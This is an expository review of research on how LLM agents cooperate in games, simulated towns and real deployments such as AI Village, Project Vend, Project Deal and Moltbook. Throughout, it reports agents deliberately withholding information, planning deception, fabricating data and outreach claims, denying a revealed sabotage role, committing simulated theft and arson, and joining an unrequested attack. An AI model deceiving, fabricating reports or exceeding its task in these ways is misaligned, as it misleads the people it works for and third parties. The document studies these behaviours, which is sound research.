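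*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared personality test scores with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. Instruction training makes a model's answers more stable, so the scores seemed to measure something real. The behaviours were risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty about uncertainty, and sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

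These links come from analysing each model separately to see how its answers and behaviour vary across prompts and settings. This analysis doesn't show whether the most agreeable model is also the most sycophantic, so it bears less directly on ranking models than the study of sexism and racism does. The researchers' persona experiment more closely resembles theory-of-mind prompting. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness on the questionnaire (estimated effect 3.95). Agreeableness goes with conformity in people, but the estimated effect on the models' sycophancy was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

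The mismatch may be smaller in more capable models. The direction of the links agreed with human findings 43–50% of the time for smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly better than chance, and all of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

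## Simulated tasks and worlds without a payoff table

Agents in a simulated office or town send messages, make plans and use tools instead of picking a labelled option, so researchers have to decide afterwards which acts to count as cooperative. Their decision can change which model looks best.

GovSim (Piatti et al., 2024) was an early template for such work. In it, small groups of agents share a resource such as a fishery, discuss how to manage it and decide how much to take. Most of the models tested failed to sustain the resource. Later researchers let agents help others at no loss to themselves, removed hints about strategy from the prompts, and built simulated towns where agents live together for weeks.

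### Helping that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model work together for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks. A public directory shows who holds what.

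Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps it. Each agent earns money only from the tasks it submits itself, but all of them are prompted to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. The benchmark was a simple policy that asks for everything it needs, sends everything others ask for and submits at once. It completed about 204 tasks. The eight models completed between 6% and 79% of that number.

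A low total could mean that agents withheld information or that they worked badly. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software makes all the requests and an agent only has to answer them, so a low total suggests unwillingness. In the other, software answers every request truthfully and an agent only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks, so a low total suggests incompetence. The table shows tasks completed as a share of the benchmark.

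| Model | Normal task | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

In the normal task, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both look like poor team members. When software answers its requests, o3 does almost everything right, but it supplies little to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite problem. In the normal task, o3 submitted only 45% of the tasks for which it held all the pieces. That figure alone would have suggested incompetence, but o3 submitted 95% when software answered its requests.

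In this task, a little reluctance to share greatly lowers an agent's chance of getting everything it needs. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each holder sends its piece with a probability of 90%, the agent has all four after one exchange 66% of the time. If the probability is 60%, this falls to 13%.

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. In the normal task, it answered 95% of requests, which doesn't suggest unwillingness. But its message counts imply that each agent received only about one request per round, whereas each starts with about seven when software makes the requests. Some of the fall from 50% to 17% may therefore come from agents that couldn't keep up with their requests, which would be a competence failure that the test treats as unwillingness.

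Other evidence suggests that at least some models are unwilling, rather than unable, to cooperate. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote before acting, and found that the weaker models often explicitly decided to withhold information. A small bonus for each truthful reply also improved the results of models that had withheld information, and a bonus shouldn't help much if a model can't cooperate.

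### Why a dilemma misses this

Suppose again that an agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction *a* of its own. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma used earlier, it cooperates only if *a* is at least 0.5. In the free-helping task, any positive *a* is enough for it to help. A purely selfish agent, with *a* equal to zero, doesn't care whether it sends a piece, so it should follow the instruction to help the group. Only an agent with a negative *a*, which prefers others to do badly, has a reason to withhold.

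All three kinds of agent can have the same score in the dilemma:

| Value placed on a partner's point | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Free helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Defects | Helps |
| 0 | Defects | Indifferent, so the instruction decides |
| −0.3 | Defects | Withholds |

A developer therefore can't infer from a dilemma score of zero whether a team of these agents will share its files. For example, DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in Li and Shirado's one-shot dilemmas, but in the free-helping task its agents supplied enough information to reach 71% of the benchmark when software made the requests. The dilemma also can't reveal a competence failure like Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

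Removing the conflict from a one-shot game doesn't solve this. In Cobben et al.'s conflict-free scenarios, models almost always chose the best joint outcome. GPT-5-mini was tested in both studies, but it answered only 45% of its colleagues' requests in the normal helping task. Choosing the better of two described outcomes is apparently much easier than answering requests round after round.

The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Explicit rules about when to ask, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, and the bonus helped models that withheld. Hiding how many tasks other agents had completed helped some models and hurt others. A developer who knew only that a team had failed would have to guess which change to make.

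The results from the eight models don't show that capability reduces cooperation, despite the paper's title. The correlation between general ability and output was 0.16, and with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The weaker o3-mini did strikingly better than o3, but that is only one comparison. All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, and each worked only with copies of itself.

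### Prompts that don't mention strategy

Earlier game-based tests found that models usually planned their deception, writing out the plan privately before making public commitments they didn't intend to keep. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the tests themselves had encouraged this. They placed agents in a resource-gathering simulation, presented the goals as a story, let the agents talk freely, and didn't mention deception or strategy in the prompts.

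Every agent ran on GPT-5.4, and the groups differed only in whether their agents' goals were aligned, competitive or a mixture of the two. Deception was most common among agents with aligned goals, occurring in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% among competitive agents and 19.31% in the groups with mixed goals.

The groups with the least reason to deceive each other did so at the highest rate, partly because competitive agents stopped talking and hoarded resources. The gap between aligned and competitive agents was 0.65 standard deviations when the researchers counted deception per message, but 2.22 when they counted it per opportunity.

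To see how this can happen, suppose, with made-up numbers, that aligned agents send messages on 90 of 100 occasions and deceive in 29% of those messages, or about 26 times. Competitive agents send messages on only 30 of 100 occasions and deceive in 22% of them, or about 7 times. Counting lies would make the competitive agents look like better partners, although they share far less.

Planning changed the most. Among aligned agents, only about 19% of the rounds with deception were premeditated rather than impulsive, compared with about 80% among competitive agents. But in 61–93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, agents sent no deceptive messages and carried out their plan by keeping quiet. If the bicycle maker's supplier knows that a shipment will be late and says nothing, checking its messages for false statements won't reveal the deception.

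A two-option game that forces an agent to commit itself does not allow such silence, so it can lead an agent that would have withheld information to make a false promise instead. A short game can also end too early to show an increase in fabrication. In the settlement, fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as resources ran down.

The experiment used only one model, so it can't show how models rank. Its rates are also hard to compare with those from other simulations. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which agents announced their next action, and the researchers checked whether they took it. Agents broke 44% of their announcements when the rules didn't permit lying and 65% when the rules permitted it. Most of the increase came from agents that announced an attack on one target and then attacked another.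 But the researchers also counted an agent as deceptive if it threatened an attack and then didn't attack, which might be a lie, a change of mind or a successful warning.

### Fifteen days in five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations for 15 days. The agents had over 120 tools, live news, New York's weather, and separate memories for events, diary entries and relationships. Their energy fell constantly, and an agent that ran out died. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give credits away or steal them.

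At the town hall, agents could propose adding rules, tools or residents, or removing a resident. Proposals needed 70% support to pass. An agent could die only if it ran out of energy or was voted out.

Akkil and colleagues ran the town four times, each time with a different model but the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In a fifth run, two agents used Claude, two used GPT-5-mini, three used Grok and three used Gemini. They counted three acts as crimes, and only if they succeeded: punching another agent, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Lies and threats did not count.

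The crime totals below come from a web post of the same name, Emergence AI's *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

These counts aren't exact. For the mixed town, the paper gives 237 violations rather than 352. It also attributes 28 fires to one agent in a table but 56 in a description of that agent. Errors of this size wouldn't eliminate the large differences between towns, but they might eliminate small ones.

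Crime totals also make agents that die early look better. Grok's agents committed about a quarter as many crimes as Gemini's, but they had only four days, and both groups averaged roughly 4.6 crimes per agent per day.

The amount of crime in a town didn't predict whether its agents survived. Gemini's town had by far the most crimes and lost nobody, so violence alone can't explain why Grok's town collapsed. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crime but failed to do what they needed to stay alive. They also never voted on the proposals before them. GPT-5-mini would rank second of the four models on crime alone, but no developer would want a team that fails to keep itself alive.

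This was probably a competence failure, which is surprising because GPT-5-mini completed 95% of the possible work in the free-helping task when software answered its requests. In that task, agents had instructions for exactly what to collect and submit. In the town, the prompt included a warning that agents would die without energy, but they had to work out for themselves how to earn credits, where to go and what to do first. Doing well in a short task with clear steps evidently doesn't guarantee doing well in a longer, less structured one.

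### One Claude agent and an arsonist

Claude's agents committed no crimes in their own town. In the mixed town, only one of the two Claude agents, called Kade, committed any. By the tenth day, a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Akkil and colleagues call this *normative drift*, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI also suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

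The evidence fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that Kade followed the same policy in both towns and retaliated only after severe provocation. It would then commit crimes only in a town where it was provoked, just as a tit-for-tat player defects only on partners who defect. Learning would be more plausible if Kade had started to steal from agents that had not harmed it, or had kept stealing after moving to a peaceful town.

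The change is also small. The two Claude agents took 8,168 actions in the mixed town, and the paper counts three as violations. One of the three is the threat, which the paper's own definition of crime excludes. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. At Kade's rate in the mixed town, that many actions would produce about 1.3 violations on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The nine other Claude agents also had no violations, which makes a real difference between the towns more likely, but Kade's violations all came from a single quarrel.

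Grok's behaviour changed much more. Violations fell from 4.6% of its agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. However, the agents' roles differed as well as their neighbours, so the change in neighbours may not explain the whole drop. In its own town, Grok played all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions call for public challenges and "physical confrontations", and a resource strategist who may use credits to "destabilize rivals". In the mixed town, Gemini played both of these roles, while Grok's agents were a scientist, a tool designer and an intelligence specialist.

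Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role. They point out that in Kade's role, Grok committed violations in 3.6% of its actions and Claude in 0.07%. But those figures come from different towns, so the neighbours differed too. A better test would keep the town the same and swap the models between roles.

Agents running on the same model also differed greatly within the mixed town. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper records there. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator. Anchor also committed fewer violations as a share of its actions, at 0.6% compared with 7.8% for Flora and 3.1% for Mira, so an average for Gemini describes none of them well.

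In the mixed town, crimes rose steeply and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the population may have developed some restraint. The company's post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents died at about that point.

### Peaceful, honest or generous

Besides measuring crime, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search all 70,489 recorded actions for deception, then checked its findings against the town's records of credits, votes and other actions. The table compares the three towns that still had residents at the end.

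| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 0 | 683 | 352 |
| Confirmed deceptive acts | 18 | 5 | 12 |
| Credits given away per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 |
| New articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 15 |

The Claude town ranks best on crime and rule-making and worst on honesty and giving. In the typical lie, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed one credit from each of them, although the records showed that it still had some. Public goods games are supposed to measure this kind of free-riding, which a count of punches and fires would not detect.

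The Claude figure needs careful reading because one lie sent to five neighbours counts five times. The deception flags in that town came from only about six episodes. Those flags include 11 messages in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced, and the researchers left these out of the 18. Claude's agents also lived for the full 15 days, so they had far more time to lie than Grok's agents did. In the mixed town, none of the confirmed deceptions came from a Claude agent.

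A high rate of gifts is also ambiguous, since it may reflect either generosity or many residents being close to running out of energy. Agents in the mixed town passed the most credits to one another, but they also ended with the most unequal holdings, and most of them died.

The checks against the records made a large difference. Of 28 messages that the classifier had flagged in the mixed town, only 12 were confirmed lies. Some of the others were true complaints about thefts and fires. Talk about future misconduct was also a poor guide to what agents did. Grok's agents offered to buy votes about 25 times, but the researchers could confirm only two such deals across all five towns, and no completed bribes. Counting offers instead of completed deals would therefore have made corruption look widespread.

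These measures make it harder to say what a game score should predict. A score could predict crime but not lying, and a developer whose agents handle invoices may care more about lying.

### What the prompts invited

Agents in the towns had both the means and some reasons to be violent. Each agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, but also described physical violence as criminal. Theft brought credits, which agents needed for energy. According to its description, agents should use the arson tool only if their character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas.

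An agent might reasonably have treated the simulation as a role-playing game. The bicycle maker's purchasing agent has no way to physically attack a supplier, and nobody has told it that intimidation will raise its standing. The crime rates therefore shouldn't be used to predict how often these models would harm anyone at work.

But the same prompts can't by themselves explain the differences between the single-model towns. Claude's and Gemini's agents had the same tools, roles and warnings, and only Gemini's used the violent tools. The models clearly responded differently to this setting. The study doesn't show whether they would rank in the same order in another setting.

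The number of runs is another weakness. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the general outcome stayed the same, but they don't say how many times, and the published figures come from one run per town. The ten agents in a town aren't independent cases, because a punch on the first day can start a feud that involves everybody. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models on this evidence. They also used cheaper models, not each developer's best.

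Emergence AI owns the platform, and its staff ran the study. The company's post concludes that autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, so the company has an interest in showing that models alone can't be trusted. It has released its prompts, settings and logs, so others can check the results.

According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the long time the agents had to develop distinct personalities. Judging by the logs, it seems that not every town needed that long. In Grok's town, two agents exchanged punches within hours of the start, and the first theft followed about an hour later. On the first day, the classifier flagged 51 actions there, 14 in Gemini's town and 5 in the mixed one. These raw counts include some false alarms, but they already separate the violent towns from the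 others.

Akkil and colleagues suggest using such early records to predict how a town will develop. A day in a realistic simulation might then be a better test for a developer than a two-minute game. But the classifier flagged nothing on the first day in either the Claude town or the GPT-5-mini town, and within a week all the agents in one of them were dead. To anticipate this difference, one of the most important here, a developer would also have had to watch how much energy and credit the agents had left.

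### The same models in games and in the town

Akkil and colleagues did not have their agents play any economic games, so their results can only be compared with game scores from other studies, which rarely tested the same model versions. Gemini 3 Flash is the only model that Tewolde and colleagues tested that was also in Akkil and colleagues' town, and even its reasoning settings may have differed. Tewolde and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, while the town used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini. The town also included Grok, which Tewolde and colleagues didn't test.

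Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both settings of Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected in the one-shot games. Those scores gave no basis for predicting that a town of Gemini agents would record 683 crimes while a town of agents on the next Claude version would record none.

The games with added features do separate the two families, but which family ranks higher depends on the feature. With a fixed partner, a mediator or contracts, one of the two Gemini settings earned more than any other model. Earnings measure success at collecting points, so an agent good at looking after itself could do well in those games and also survive 15 days in a violent town. With changing partners and a simple record of their behaviour, Gemini did worst, achieving 28% of the possible gain with reasoning and 20% without, compared with 38% for Claude.

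That last setting is perhaps the most like a town, because its agents meet many others and remember what they did. Its ranking of the two families also matches the crime figures, but with only two families, the rankings would match by chance half the time.

Three of the town's models also have scores in the tests by Cobben and colleagues or by Affonso, under the same model names:

| Model | One-shot stories (Cobben and colleagues) | Repeated games (Affonso) | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Agents alive at the end |
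|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 6% | 0.4 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 57% | 5.3 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | Not tested | 4.6 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5-mini ranks ahead of Gemini 3 Flash in the one-shot stories and on violation rates, but Gemini ranks ahead in the repeated games and on survival. Someone defending either test could therefore choose the outcome that agrees with it. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla warned of the same problem in studies of people. To avoid it, the researcher would have to decide before running the town whether the score is meant to predict how rarely agents harm one another or how well they keep one another alive.

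## Observations of agents in real use

Since 2025, groups of agents have used real email accounts, sold goods to paying customers and posted on a public social network. Their mistakes can affect people outside the group, and they meet situations that no researcher planned. But few of these projects had a control group, and the evidence comes mostly from logs and observers' accounts.

### AI Village

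In AI Village, agents running on different companies' models pursue goals together. AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities, runs the project and lets anyone watch. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, an account for email and documents, and a place in a group chat. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* covers the first 30 days, when four agents raised money for a charity while people took part in the chat.

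The AI Village agents at first ran for two hours every weekday. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that by the end of that year 11 agents were running for four hours a day, and 19 models had worked on 16 goals of 20 to 80 hours each. The project has since grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Tekofsky writes for the project and Kozobarich followed it from outside, but both rely on the same runs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

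The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the project closed the chat to outsiders, they sold $200 of merchandise and recruited 39 people for an experiment. It's unclear how much cooperation contributed to these results. In a few trials, the project gave one of its goals to a single agent, which typically did about as well as the whole Village. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes a Google DeepMind study with a similar result, in which teams often did worse than one agent unless the job split into independent parts.

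The best-supported case of agents helping rivals comes from a competition to play the most games in a week. Agents announced in a shared chat which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the project repeated the goal without the chat, agents stayed with whichever game they had tried first. The agents who made the announcements may only have been reporting their progress, rather than trying to help.

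### Repeated work and shared errors

Agents in the Village often duplicate work because of how their memory works. After 40 actions, an agent has to decide what to add to its memory file, and it condenses the file when it gets too long. Kozobarich found that the agents write guides but don't point newcomers to them, and record lessons they later have to learn again. They can search the Village's history but seldom benefit from it. This is a competence failure, since the agents that wrote the guides were trying to help.

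Agents also wasted time by agreeing too readily. When the project asked for ideas on using a tool for hiring people, one agent suggested a scavenger hunt. The others praised the idea and added time capsules, environmental sensors and a follow-the-sun schedule across 24 time zones. Within five minutes the plan was too big to carry out. The agents would still have scored very high on a measure of cooperation that counted supportive replies.

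The false report that wasted the most time came from OpenAI's o3, which invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Tekofsky attributes this to o3's habit of filling gaps with plausible data and then forgetting that the data was fake. The project removed o3 after months of similar incidents.

Deliberate fabrication seems to have been rarer. The project reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. But agents also made false claims that served their interests without expressing that intention, so the total number of misleading reports was probably higher.

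One of these claims became more exaggerated as agents passed it on. The agents had built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one, which the agents recorded in memory as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. Tekofsky reports that during this project and a later one, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims, though only dozens reached anyone. In one sense the agents cooperated well, but at the expense of the people they wrote to.

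Agents also misjudged one another. In a game about sabotage, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any agent that rolled a one had to hide a reference to an egg in the group's shared code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the logs, but the group came to doubt them, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. In another incident, DeepSeek claimed to see a hidden message in the irregular indentation of GPT-5's code, and the agents voted GPT-5 out even though there was no message.

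The group therefore doubted good evidence against one agent and punished another on bad evidence. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players can usually see who defected. Errors can also persist in memory. After the group voted to expel an agent because of a technical fault, a member of the project's staff explained what had happened. The agents let the vote stand, and one recorded that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

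Gemini 2.5 Pro caused a different kind of obstruction. It repeatedly misclicked, concluded that its computer was broken and told the other agents, who began to doubt their own computers. The same model did best in Yadav and colleagues' free-helping task, but its readiness to share information was little help here because the information was wrong.

### A manager that rarely refused

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's offices, with real stock and customers. It lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave too many discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

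Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager, which denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale price. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

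Agreement between these two agents was bad for the business because a supervisor sometimes has to refuse. Anthropic thinks the manager shared the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A third agent, which made custom merchandise, was more successful, perhaps because its job was clearly separate. Anthropic also changed the shop's tools, instructions and models during this period, so the results can't isolate the effect of adding either the manager or the merchandise agent.

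Cooperation can do much more damage than a careless refund. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that several hundred OpenAI agents being tested had joined an attack nobody had asked for.

The journalist Evan Ratliff had similar trouble with unproductive agreement when he staffed a start-up, HurumoAI, with agents. They began planning a company outing and continued after he had logged off. R&D World reports that they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours, which used up $30 of credit. Ratliff then limited how often each agent could speak, but according to Science News they often used their turns to compliment one another. One agent's instructions gave it the title of chief executive, but it had no control over the others.

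### A market with a comparison group

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to the bicycle maker's position, because its agents negotiated for people who wanted different things. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 and a week to trade in an office marketplace without consulting the employee. The agents completed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

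Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one run determined who received what. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. This random assignment makes the comparison between models much more reliable than any evidence from the Village or the shop.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For items that sold at least twice across the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. If a buyer values an item more than its seller does, a deal can benefit both, and the price determines how they split the gain. Opus therefore did better at both reaching agreements and getting a larger share of the gain, two abilities that a single cooperation score could not distinguish.

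The people involved didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A researcher who judged the models by these ratings alone would have concluded that they performed equally well.

Employees' instructions to their agents had little measurable effect. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard, but hard bargaining did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, mostly because they had named higher asking prices in their interviews. In Ye and colleagues' games, by contrast, Haiku 4.5's cooperation depended heavily on the wording of its persona. This comparison isn't a direct test of whether a prompt's effect carries over from games to a market, because the instructions differed and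 employees chose their own rather than being assigned them at random. Developers still have reason to test a prompt in the market where they plan to use it.

The participants were also colleagues spending money Anthropic had given them, and Anthropic didn't make the market especially competitive. A week of trading with coworkers may not show what agents do when a supplier has a strong incentive to cheat.

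### Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum meant only for agents, opened in January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. It has more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). Researchers could use such a large population to study how agents treat strangers, but many of the posts may reflect what people told the agents to write.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. Agents on Moltbook normally wake at regular intervals, so regular posting suggests autonomy and irregular posting suggests human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. After a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, the irregular accounts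 came back first, which supports the method. But a person can also tell an agent what to write on a regular schedule, so some of the 15.3% may have posted content that people directed.

The agents had few sustained exchanges. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation. Autonomous agents also returned each other's comments at a rate 23 times lower than people do in human social networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that agents may have been mostly imitating social media superficially. Conditional cooperation has little chance to develop when agents rarely return to the same partner.

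*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more social behavior. Agents adopted the conventions of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Early hostile posts made later replies in a thread more hostile, but individual agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped responding instead. A player in a standard prisoner's dilemma can't leave, so it may sometimes defect when it would have preferred to leave.

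Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for agents solving technical problems together. Among 60,045 technical threads, they found 164 with at least three agents, five comments and half an hour of discussion. Only 11 of these (6.7%) counted as successes, and the 164 threads scored much worse on average than comparable threads with a single agent.

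This is weak evidence that the agents cooperated badly. Yee and Koh warn that problems which attract a long discussion may be harder. Their quality score also gives 70% of its weight to code, tests and valid syntax, so a thread that solved a problem by explaining it, without code, could score at most 0.3, below the pass mark of 0.5. Successful threads averaged 21 participants, compared with 9.4 for the others, so having more agents doesn't seem to have been the problem in itself.

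Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether the agents' behavior there was social. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that agents may coordinate when they have a shared task with real consequences, which Moltbook didn't give them. The Village fits this explanation because its agents had common goals and exchanged information. But there were also far fewer of them, and they had different tools, so the shared task may not be the only reason for the difference.

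### The limits of watching

A single observation can prove that something is possible, even without a control group. For example, it can show that one agent's invented contact list can make a whole team lose a day's work. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as "existence proofs" for this reason, and warns that another run might have gone quite differently.

Estimating how often agents cooperate, or which model cooperates most, is harder. The Village has one copy of each model, with one memory, so a habit may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy. Models also join and leave, and later ones work on different goals alongside different models. Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 were more truthful and stayed on task longer than those from the spring, so an average over the year would describe neither group.

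Reports also favour memorable events. Readers learn about the day a false denial persuaded the group, but not how many false claims the agents checked and rejected. Companies that report on their own models may choose which trials to publish. No two projects measure cooperation in the same way. In the search for the contact list, o3's colleagues were all willing to join in but none achieved anything useful, so whether they cooperated depends on whether the measure is willingness or results.

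| Setting | Model behind each agent recorded? | Comparison available | Game scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Yes | A few single-agent trials, and one goal repeated without shared chat | None |
| Project Vend | Yes | Earlier phase, with many other changes | None |
| Project Deal | Yes | Random assignment of two models | None |
| Moltbook, in Yee and Koh's data | No | Matched single-agent threads | None |

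None of these reports pairs its observations with economic-game scores for the same models, and an outsider can't easily do so either. Li and Shirado scored three models that also worked in the Village (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), but the Village has no cooperation rate to compare with those scores. Nobody can tell which model wrote a post in Yee and Koh's data, so the posts can't be matched to a model's scores.

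To make such a comparison possible, a project would have to log:

- the exact model version, settings, instructions and memory of each agent at the start of every session
- every occasion on which one agent could have helped another, including those on which it did nothing
- whether an agent that didn't help had refused, failed to notice or tried and failed
- who gained and who lost, including people outside the group
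- uneventful sessions as well as striking ones

The researchers would also have to run the games on the same model versions before the work began, preferably both with a plain prompt and with the agents' actual instructions and memories. To find out whether an intervention's effect in the games carries over to real work, they could test a new instruction in the games and give the same instruction to a randomly chosen half of the teams.

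Even a perfect log of the Village would cover only 19 models, too few to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than about a quarter of the time. Anthropic's marketplace would be easier to extend. Researchers could randomly assign a dozen or more models to traders, keep the same traders for several months, and record which agents kept their promises after a better offer arrived.
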